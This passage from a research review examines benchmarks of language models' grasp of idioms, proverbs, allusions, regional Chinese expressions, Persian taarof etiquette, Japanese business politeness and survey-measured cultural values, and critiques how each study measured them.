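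Other results from the same study are harder to dismiss. When Attia and colleagues asked for the incorrect explanation instead of the correct one, average accuracy on the full set of idioms fell from 76.3% to 71.0%. With only two options, anyone who knows which explanation is right also knows which is wrong. Unless the models mishandled the reversed instruction, some of their original correct answers must have been lucky or fragile. The list of options had evidently helped a great deal too, because models did badly when they had to write explanations themselves. An LLM judge gave their explanations of idioms an average of 2.2 out of 5, and people who graded a sample gave slightly lower scores.

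Accuracy in choosing explanations fell from 90.9% on English proverbs to 86.6% on Arabic proverbs and 76.3% on the Egyptian idioms. To check whether memory explained this order, the researchers removed the last word of each proverb and asked the models to supply it. The models completed 75.4% of the English proverbs but only 10.7% of the Arabic ones. They could therefore explain many Arabic proverbs that they couldn't recite, so word-for-word recall can't fully account for their accuracy. They may still have remembered the general meaning, and a model can sometimes reject a wrong explanation because it sounds odd. The score on idioms may also be low because the phrases come from a 1949 book. Some have probably fallen out of use, and young Egyptians might not know them either.

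The researchers also asked models whether each expression was positive, negative or neutral, and counted only the items on which three native speakers agreed. Models did 22 points better on average when they saw an idiom's explanation instead of the idiom. This suggests that they could often judge the tone once they had the meaning, and that finding the meaning was a large part of the difficulty.

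In a follow-up study, *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) tested whether teaching models more about Arab culture helps them understand idioms. They gave four small models extra training on about 1,000 examples of various kinds of Arabic material. Questions and answers about Arab culture made no reliable difference to the models' understanding of idioms. Explanations of poems raised it by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.3), but most of that gain came from one model. A thousand examples is not many, and few of them are likely to have concerned the customs behind these particular idioms. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against a link between cultural knowledge and understanding idioms, but it suggests that a small amount of general cultural training is not enough to improve that understanding much.

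### Removing the answer a model remembers

Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, tried to make memory misleading. Their benchmark, ProverbIT, gives the beginning of 100 common Italian proverbs, each with four false endings and the option "none of the other answers", which is always correct. They illustrate the false endings with the English proverb "Actions speak louder than words":

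- "prouder than swords" (similar in sound)
- "at higher volume compared to speech" (a literal synonym)
- "quieter than words" (the opposite)
- "when they do" (trivial)

The researchers told models to complete the proverb exactly. In a comparison test, they added the true ending to the list. The first two columns below give accuracy in each test. Each model answered every question three times. The last column gives how many times in 300 answers it chose the opposite ending when the true one was missing.

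| | True ending offered (%) | True ending removed (%) | Opposite ending chosen (of 300 answers) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o3 | 98 | 86 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 99 | 73 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 64 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 94 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 12 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 6 | 60 |

Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised patterns instead of understanding what the proverbs mean. The errors only partly support this. For most models, the most common error was choosing a literal synonym, which accounted for 87% of o3's errors. A model that accepts "at higher volume compared to speech" as the ending of "Actions speak louder than words" has ignored the requirement for exact wording but kept the meaning. If it had relied only on recall of the words, it would have rejected that ending.

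The opposite endings are better evidence of recognition without understanding, because they often keep nearly all the original words. The Italian proverb "Chi dorme non piglia pesci" means that whoever sleeps catches no fish, and its opposite ending only drops the "non". Gemini 2.5 Flash chose opposite endings in more than a quarter of its answers, while o3 hardly ever did. But a model can also choose the opposite ending because it recalls the proverb incorrectly. In one printed example, Qwen 3 incorrectly gave the Italian for "out of sight, out of mind" as "far from the eyes, close to the heart", and so chose the opposite ending.

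The correct option is always "none of the others" and always comes last, so a model that tends to avoid that answer loses marks even on proverbs it understands. The researchers didn't give the test to Italian speakers, some of whom might also have picked a close synonym.

Matching proverbs across languages is a fairer way to separate meaning from wording, since equivalent proverbs often use different images. *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026) first puts 1,000 well-known Persian proverbs into short dialogues and gives models four options for what the speaker meant. All eight models got between 90% and 94% right. Most errors were plausible but wrong interpretations. The models rarely chose the literal distractor, unlike those in PILAPS, perhaps because the figurative meaning of a famous proverb is also its usual one.

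For each of 700 Persian proverbs, the models then had to choose the equivalent from two English proverbs. The wrong choice resembled the Persian proverb in wording, tone or imagery but had a different meaning. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models could identify what many proverbs meant in a conversation but often couldn't match them to English ones with the same meaning.

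Part of the difference may come from the dialogues, which can reveal a proverb's meaning. In Kinayat, adding a sentence of context raised accuracy by almost 11 points. Repeating the Persian questions with the proverb deleted would show how many a model can answer from the conversation alone, but Kalhor and Bahrak don't report doing this. They also report no human scores, which matters for the matching task because people can disagree about rough equivalents.

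### Proverbs that fewer websites explain

Testing obscure proverbs is another partial check on whether models rely on memory. *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) collected 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, about two-thirds of them in forms of Arabic, and tested seven models on samples of these.

In the first task, models explained proverbs in English, and native speakers rated each model's explanations of 310 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.70, while three small open models scored between 0.24 and 0.31. Ratings were about 0.75 for English and Italian and 0.62 for Classical and Modern Standard Arabic. They were lower for Arabic dialects and lowest for Hindi and Kashmiri.

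We would expect roughly this order if models did best on proverbs that many texts explain. But a scarcity of text can't easily explain why Hindi is at the bottom, since it has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large written literature. Each language's score also rests on only about ten proverbs. Dialect proverbs are harder both to read and to remember, so we can't tell which problem caused the low scores on dialects.

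In the second task, models sorted proverbs into 20 categories, such as "Friendship, Conflict & Social Relations" and "Appearance vs. Reality". A proverb about a false friend could reasonably go in either of these. The best model matched the answer key only 35% of the time. When Chafik and colleagues had second annotators categorise samples in nine varieties, the second annotators agreed with the first only 56% of the time (kappa 0.52). The model still did worse than a second person, but the highest score it could realistically have reached was far below 100%.

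The hardest task was to produce an equivalent proverb in another language. No model gave the expected proverb more than 1.4% of the time, but this score is too strict to be informative because it counts a different proverb with the same meaning as a failure. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning was too lenient, giving the best model 0.83 and the worst 0.78. Neither measure shows how often models produced an acceptable proverb.

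### Spotting a regional expression and misreading it

An expression can also mean different things within one language. In a Malaysian or Singaporean coffee shop, the Chinese words for "kick ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. In one question from *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a speaker recalls liking a cup of "kick ball" as a child. One mistaken reply scolds the speaker for playing football in a coffee shop.

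RegioZH has 2,607 multiple-choice questions by local writers from five Chinese-speaking regions. A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Average of 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
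| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

The best model on Hong Kong questions, DeepSeek-V3.1, came within a point of people, while the best on Singapore questions, GPT-5.1, trailed them by almost 22 points, even though the models' averages were similar for the two places. A developer who tested only on mainland or Taiwanese Chinese would miss the weakness on Singapore questions.

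To find out where the errors arose, Zheng and colleagues measured attention in some of the models, chiefly GLM-4-32B. Attention weights control how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. They left out Hong Kong because its questions are largely in Cantonese. Among the other four regions, Singaporean expressions received the most attention in the model's final layer, yet the model gave the correct answers to Singapore questions the lowest probability. The high attention makes it unlikely that the model simply ignored these expressions, though it doesn't prove that the model identified them as regional.

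A more direct check was to have GLM explain the regional terms. For the Singapore questions it had answered wrongly, only 40% of its explanations were correct, so many of those errors probably came from not knowing the term. For the Singapore questions it had answered correctly, 69% of its explanations were correct, so it sometimes chose the right answer while misexplaining the key expression. For mainland questions, about half of its explanations were correct even when its answer was wrong, which suggests it had trouble combining several expressions or applying them to the situation.

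Models also seem to have some knowledge that they don't use. Telling a model to act as a regional expert improved accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The gain averaged just under 4 points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. The researchers caution that the prompt may also change how a model tends to answer.

French shows a similar divide. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2026) reports that 66% of 111 models did significantly worse on Quebec idioms than on expressions from metropolitan France, while 9% did better on the Quebec idioms. The two sets contain different phrases, so some of the gap could be because the Quebec phrases are harder.

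### Recognising an allusion in a new text

Allusions allow a cleverer test of memory, because a researcher can hide a famous source in a text that nobody has seen. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) does this with the American novelist Cormac McCarthy, whose prose often echoes the King James Bible. Critics have written about many of these echoes, so a model that identifies one may only be repeating a critic.

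Cameron gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirteen short passages and asked what allusions they contained:

- Three passages by McCarthy had biblical allusions that critics had documented.
- Three had apparent allusions that Cameron could not find in the criticism.
- Four were imitations of McCarthy that another language model had written minutes earlier, with biblical echoes planted in them.
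- Three were imitations with no biblical echoes.

All three models found all four planted echoes. If they had depended on remembered criticism, they should have done best on the documented allusions and failed on the planted ones. One planted passage took the biblical assurance that God has numbered the hairs on people's heads and applied it to sparrows, and GPT-5 pointed out the change. On the passages without echoes, the only false alarm was one tentative suggestion by GPT-5.

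The three models did worst on the allusion that critics had discussed most. In *The Road*, the clocks stop at 1:17, which critics connect with Revelation 1:17. Gemini mentioned the verse only tentatively, and the other two models missed it. No shared wording links the clock to the verse, so a model has to think of reading the time as a chapter and verse.

The experiment is good evidence that these models can find a biblical echo without having read about it. They still depend on memory, since they have to know the Bible well, and a filter that blocks long recitations stopped Gemini's first answer about one planted echo. The planted passages also kept recognisable phrases, such as "of few days and full of trouble", whereas many literary allusions are subtler. The models' score was perfect, but four such passages are too few to show how reliably they find echoes.

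Cameron also built a larger system to search all twelve of McCarthy's novels. It found 62 of 115 documented allusions, or 54%. It missed most of the others because an earlier step, which looked for shared rare words, never passed the two relevant passages to a language model. The system also proposed 234 allusions that Cameron found in no earlier criticism. For example, a character dreams that rain has worn away any writing on some stones, but that the order in a horse's heart lies where rain can't reach it. The system linked this to Jeremiah, where God promises to write his law in people's hearts. That connection is attractive, but Cameron concedes that some of the proposals are debatable, and nobody has measured how many are false.

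Detecting an allusion and identifying it are different abilities, as tests on classical Chinese show. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4 on both in March 2024. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time about whether a passage contained an allusion, against 82% for students of Chinese literature, but its F1 for naming the allusion was only 0.09, against 0.78 for the students. Access to a reference collection of allusions raised this to 0.47, so missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. A specialised model with only 1.8 billion parameters reached 0.76. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so these scores are useful mainly as evidence that the two abilities differ.

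### Hinting without giving the answer away

Finally, someone who understands indirect language should be able to produce it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tests this with a game based on *Dixit*, a board game. One of four players secretly chooses a picture and gives a clue. The other three add pictures of their own, then guess which one the clue-giver chose. The clue-giver scores only if some but not all of them guess correctly, so a good clue must be neither obvious nor obscure.

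Seven models played 100 games against one another. Depending on the model, 52% to 76% of clues were so obvious that every other player guessed the picture, and no more than 8% were too obscure. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", a pun that is indirect in form but still gives the picture away.

The natural way to avoid this is to refer to something that only one other player knows. When Ahuja and colleagues gave two players the same stories and told them the stories were shared, the strongest models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. Without being told, models rarely worked out that another player knew the same stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro still based 83% of its clues on the stories in that case, but its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared knowledge only about 5% of the time.

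No people played, so it is unclear how much worse this is than human performance. Whether a clue is obvious also depends on who is guessing. If language models make similar associations, they may find one another's clues unusually easy, and a human group might have found some of the same clues suitably difficult.

The researchers also had models interpret short allegories of 27 historical events, which other models had written without naming the people or places involved. GPT-5 identified the event 93% of the time when told to act as a historian and look for historical connections. When told to act as a "deep reader", without the instructions to look for historical connections, its rate was 45%, or 57% if it also saw an author's name typical of the culture. The name may have helped partly by revealing the country. But the difference between 45% and 93% comes from the role and instructions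 alone, so a model that doesn't mention an allusion may still be able to explain it when asked.

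## Can models give the reply that a culture's politeness rules expect?

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." An outsider might thank the driver warmly and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof, the Persian ritual of offering, declining and insisting, and would insist on paying. The outsider's response is polite but doesn't follow Persian custom. Language models often make the same mistake, at least when they reply in English.

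### How a scenario specifies the right reply

The taxi ride comes from TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios that *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses to test what models say in such situations. Each scenario specifies a setting, the user's role, the model's role, some context, what the user says, and the behaviour that Persian custom calls for. The model is given everything except the expected behaviour and writes the next line. In one scenario, set in an office in Iran, the user is the boss and the model is an employee. The boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" Custom calls for the employee to decline at first.

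The researchers found 30 kinds of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote the original scenarios by hand. GPT-4 then produced two variants of each, changing the people and places but keeping the expected behaviour, so the 450 scenarios are less varied than 450 separately written ones would be. Five native speakers reviewed them all.

In 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place. In one, the model plays a CEO at a meeting, and an employee offers the CEO some traditional tea brought from home. Declining could seem disrespectful, so the CEO should accept. Without such scenarios, a model could get a high score by refusing every offer and deflecting every compliment.

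Real taarof takes several turns, but the model writes only one reply. Some scenarios make up for this by describing the earlier turns. In one, a guest has declined chocolate a couple of times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." By then, custom calls for the guest to accept, but a non-Iranian who took the test replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" In the scenario where a boss offers coffee, however, a model that declines is marked correct even if it would also have declined every later offer.

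### What models and people scored

Sadr and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups, including heritage speakers, who have a family background in the language. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the expectation, with all scenarios in English.

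| | Custom calls for taarof | Taarof is out of place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know taarof. Their high scores in the second column are weak evidence that they understand it, because an ordinary direct reply is usually right in those scenarios.

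Native speakers did not respond as expected in almost one case out of five. Some may not use taarof in every situation, or the expected behaviour may be too rigid for some scenarios. The human scores also come from few people and only a fifteenth of the scenarios, so the gap of at least 40 points between native speakers and models is approximate, though still much too large to dismiss.

The models scored higher on the scenarios that call for taarof when the researchers translated them into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude gained 25.2, while Llama and Dorna gained only 12.8 and 11.0. The larger models therefore had considerable knowledge of taarof that they didn't use in English. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts barely changed those models' scores, so mentioning the country did little to bring out that knowledge. Someone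 who asks in English for help with a message to an Iranian mother-in-law may get worse advice than the model could give.

*TARAZ* (2026), a later Persian benchmark, cites these gains as a reason to test cultural understanding in the language itself. That seems right, though a better score in Persian needn't mean better reasoning about the situation. A model may produce ritual phrases just because they are common in Persian conversation.

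Some replies followed the custom but gave an odd reason for doing so. When a woman offered to pay at a restaurant, GPT-4o insisted on paying because, it said, the man customarily covers the meal. The taarof rule here applies to both sexes, and the prompt hadn't said that the model was playing a man. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined because it said sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". Across 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when he was a man, and Claude showed a similar gap. Part of the models' success with women may therefore come from stereotypes about women.

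### Why a politeness classifier is misleading

An easier way to check a model's politeness would be to run its replies through a classifier, a small program that sorts texts by how polite they sound. Sadr and colleagues tried this with Intel's Polite Guard, which rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies "polite" or "somewhat polite". Only 41.7% of all the replies met the Persian expectation, so at least half of the replies given those two ratings did not.

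One of these answered the offer of a co-worker's lunch with "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The wording is polite, but the reply fails because the speaker should have declined first. The same sentence would have been a good answer to the employee with the special tea. Whether the reply is right depends on who made the offer and where, so even a better classifier can't detect the error if it examines only the wording.

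### How far to trust the grading

GPT-4 graded the replies in TaarofBench. It received the scenario, the model's reply and a description of the expected behaviour, and answered yes or no on whether the reply fit the description. This is easier than judging taarof unaided, because GPT-4 only has to compare two texts. But mistakes in the description carry over into the grades, and GPT-4 may reject a reply that an Iranian would find acceptable for a reason the description doesn't cover.

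To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand and agreed with it on 47 (94%). With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. This agreement is high enough to establish that models did badly in English, but not to rank models whose scores are a few points apart.

The researchers report no separate check on replies in Persian, where a judge may have more trouble. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a safety test in which models often refused harmful requests indirectly in Persian, explaining themselves first or offering alternatives. The judge model missed these refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. If GPT-4 had the same weakness, it would have marked some good taarof replies as failures, and the true gain from Persian prompts would be larger than reported.

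Some of the published verdicts are also debatable. In one scenario, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of the car, and the grandchild is expected to leave the better seat to him. The judge failed Llama's original reply, which was a request to sit in the back to look out of the window. After extra training, Llama's reply was a request to sit in the back because "i don't want to take your seat", and the judge passed it. Both replies leave the grandfather the front seat, though the second is more deferential.

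### Can training teach taarof?

Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy from 37.2% to 57.6% on scenarios that call for taarof. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, raised it to 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer a good reply over a bad one, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The researchers tested Llama on scenarios they had kept out of training, along with variants of those scenarios. Preference training also raised accuracy where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so Llama hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

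Some of Llama's improvement may consist of learning what GPT-4 accepts, because GPT-4 labelled many of the training replies, wrote others, and then graded the trained model. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that Llama had nearly caught up with native speakers. In one example, a friend at a cinema offers to pay for the popcorn, and the trained model protests, "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 passed this reply, which uses an appropriate politeness formula but wrongly places the speakers at home.

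### Later evidence on Persian

All five models tested on TaarofBench date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still uses the taarof result as its clear example of models defaulting to English-style directness. It says that systems with memory and more knowledge of the user should adapt better, but that there is little evidence of this yet.

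The newer Persian studies also use small or old models. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, asked seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters whether people in short scenes had followed Persian custom. The test covers 81 customs and beliefs, including taarof. In one pair, a family either stands up when an elderly aunt enters or greets her warmly while seated. Six of the seven models recognised fewer than half the violations, mostly because they tended to answer yes.

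Llama 3.1 was the exception and recognised 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of it with extra Persian training, recognised only 30% of them but 91% of the correct behaviour, against 63% for Llama. Its average over the two kinds of scene was about 61%, compared with 68% for Llama. The Persian training mainly made the model more likely to judge behaviour correct, though Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that it destroyed the model's critical reasoning. It is still hard to argue that the training helped, and in TaarofBench the original Dorna did no better than plain Llama 3 in English. More Persian text doesn't seem to be enough to teach a small model when a custom applies.

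Politeness in Persian also depends on grammar. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 correctly produced a form that shows respect, but not a rarer one that shows both respect and intimacy. A model with this weakness might sound respectful but distant when addressing a beloved aunt.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of one politeness ritual is too narrow to measure how well a model fits a culture. The objection is fair as a warning against treating a TaarofBench score as a score for "Persian culture". But a narrow test also lets researchers say fairly precisely what a good reply must do, which is harder when the task is a whole email.

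### Translating an email into Japanese

A translator is given the content of a message but still has to decide how polite the translation should be. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. In the first of three prompts, they only asked for a translation into Japanese. In the second, they added that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitably respectful tone. In the third, they also explained the rules of Japanese business etiquette.

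With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped the pronouns that Japanese usually omits, but it kept the supervisor's first name and added only an honorific such as "-san". The second prompt, which described the reader, produced family names. The third, which gave full instructions, also produced job titles, as those instructions recommended. Tenzer and colleagues describe a steady progression in several features, but their counts often show a single jump. For example, expressions that intensify a statement, mostly apologies and thanks, appeared 7 times in both the English emails and the plain translations, 15 times with the second prompt, and 13 times with the third.

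The ratings show a similar pattern. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate the tone of each translation was, from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the second and 5.83 for the third. Both longer prompts beat the plain one, but the difference between the two longer prompts wasn't statistically significant. Telling the model who will read the email is therefore worthwhile, although the benefit is modest and the plain translations were already well above the midpoint. Without ratings of a human translator's work, we can't tell how much better the translations could have been.

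The raters didn't see the English originals, so they couldn't check whether a translation had become more polite by changing what the writer said. In the request, the American employee asks for two more days because a dashboard is out of date. The translation with full instructions adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This is a conventional way to soften a request in Japanese, but the employee never admitted to such a failure and, without knowing Japanese, wouldn't notice the addition. Whether it is good translation depends on whether the supervisor would read the phrase as a polite formula or as a real admission.

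### When people adopt a model's manners

People also adopt a model's style in their own language, where they can check every word. Sakai and colleagues asked Japanese and American employees to write one email alone, then two more with ready-made AI drafts available. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic. In a request for leave to attend a wedding, the direct draft described missing the event as "truly not an option for me", while the indirect one included an apology for "this selfish request".

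Japanese participants used 3.70 fewer markers of indirectness and softening per hundred words with the direct draft than when writing alone, but the indirect draft changed their count by only 0.23. Americans used 4.90 more with the indirect draft and 0.53 fewer with the direct one.

This asymmetry arises because people edited the draft so little, even when it didn't sound like them. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so nearly everyone ended up close to its style, and those who had started furthest away moved most.

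This probably happens less at work than it did in the experiment. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed strongly in style, and the boss was imaginary. They also analysed only people who had opened both drafts, which excluded 50 of 139 Americans but only 3 of 89 Japanese. Some of the Americans who opened neither said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

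The emails came from newer models than those in TaarofBench: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three still used substantially more markers when prompted in Japanese than in English. But a count of apologies, like a politeness classifier, can't show whether an apology suits the occasion. No supervisor read the emails, so we don't know whether a Japanese supervisor would have minded the direct ones.

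## Do survey questions measure a model's cultural values?

Researchers most often study a language model's cultural values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Averaged over many questions and wordings, the answers suggest that models lean towards values common in Western countries. These answers are much less reliable for measuring one particular model's values, and they only weakly predict how a model behaves outside the questionnaire.

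### From a questionnaire to a map

Researchers usually take the questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. One question is "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). A researcher puts the question to a model, usually tells it to reply with only a number, and compares the reply with each country's average answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses this method to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the survey.

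Many studies reduce a model's survey answers to a point on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, obedience to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which place less weight on them. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, political participation and quality of life.

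*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. Factor analysis combines each person's answers into two scores, and a country's coordinates are the averages of those scores. Researchers convert a model's ten answers into coordinates in the same way. Studies scale the map differently, so a distance of 0.4 may be much larger in one study than in another.

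### Early evidence of a Western lean

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) adapted survey questions for three older models that fill in missing words. For example, they removed the last word of "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is important" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "important" and "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each matched to one country. The models' answers differed between languages, but these differences correlated only weakly with the differences between the countries' survey results.

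*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), the best-known later study, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, 0.20 units away, and farthest from Jordan, 4.10 units away. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied more between traditional and secular values.

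These may not be the models' own values. The prompt began, "You are an average human being", so GPT-4o may have been estimating what most people think. If so, the estimate was poor, because its answers were close to Finnish values, which differ from those of the average human being. Either way, a user who didn't mention a country might get Western assumptions. Tao and colleagues suggest that the Western lean could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

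### Three assumptions behind the method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind such studies and tested them on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**Stability** means that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the test's format changes. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Separately, they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change alters a question's meaning, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore change a model's apparent values by more than people's values typically differ between countries.

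A hiring task also tested stability, though less directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions defined by the researcher Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated the letters. On a preference scale from −1 to 1, asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had an effect of 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation, but only 0.015 for power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also shifted some preferences. This result is less worrying, because a coach might reasonably read a letter differently from an employer.

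Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on the order of options and the length of a scale. Khan and colleagues' experiment shows that a difference between two models means little if researchers asked them questions in different formats. It doesn't show how much less stable the models' answers are than people's, because Khan and colleagues didn't give people both versions of their questions.

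**Extrapolability** means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores six cultural dimensions, as people from 65 countries. They then grouped the countries by their scores, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller selection. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance.

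The same was true of the human data, so this weakness comes from summarising any culture by a few dimensions and is not specific to language models. A model that answers like Finns about religion, for example, may still disagree with them about hierarchy. The match rose above 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) with more dimensions, but some of that rise is automatic because the larger selections contain most of the information in the full set.

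**Steerability** means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. Earlier evidence for it was mixed. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was born and lived in a particular country, the average distance between its answers and the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model.

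Khan and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion after telling models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and the human ones was 6.14 times the distance between two countries' human answers. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers as examples. To predict Japanese opinion, a researcher would usually have done better with data from another country than with a model answering as a Japanese person.

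Some of this gap probably comes from asking for a single answer. On a four-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a model can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If a country's average is 0.5, even the closest answer is off by 0.17, which is more than the standard deviation between countries.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoided this problem by asking models for the probability of every option and averaging ten such replies per question. They tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. When the prompt named a country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. Placing every country at the centre of this map would give an error of about 0.40. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the surveyed positions.

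This is good evidence that recent models can be steered towards a country's average, though less well for some countries than others. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models' information also seemed out of date, because their answers best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. Adding the year to the prompt didn't correct this. In ten countries whose values had moved clearly in one direction, the typical model's answers reflected only about half of the change.

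The World Values Survey publishes its results, so the models may have partly memorised them in training. A model that predicts Jordanian answers well does not necessarily hold Jordanian values, or recognise them when a Jordanian expresses them in conversation.

### How much of an answer is noise?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the researchers asked 12 models the map's ten questions and separated three sources of variation. The first is random variation when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The second is variation between 30 wordings of the instructions, which were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. The third is the difference between models, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal. They measured each as a standard deviation and combined them for every pair of model and question:

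noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

On the question about the importance of God, for example, Google's small model Gemma2-2B had a standard deviation of 1.62 points between repeats and 1.52 between wordings. The 12 models' average answers had a standard deviation of 1.90. Gemma's ratio is therefore (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65, meaning its own answers varied more than the models differed from one another. For Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 0 and 0.37, which gives a ratio of 0.37 / 1.90 = 0.19. So a single answer is a rough guide to Qwen's usual answer but not to Gemma's.

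The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate. The Western lean still reappeared, since every model they could place was in the self-expressive half of the map. This table shows where some of these models fell with neutral instructions, averaged over ten wordings. Higher numbers mean more self-expressive and more secular.

| | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
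|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
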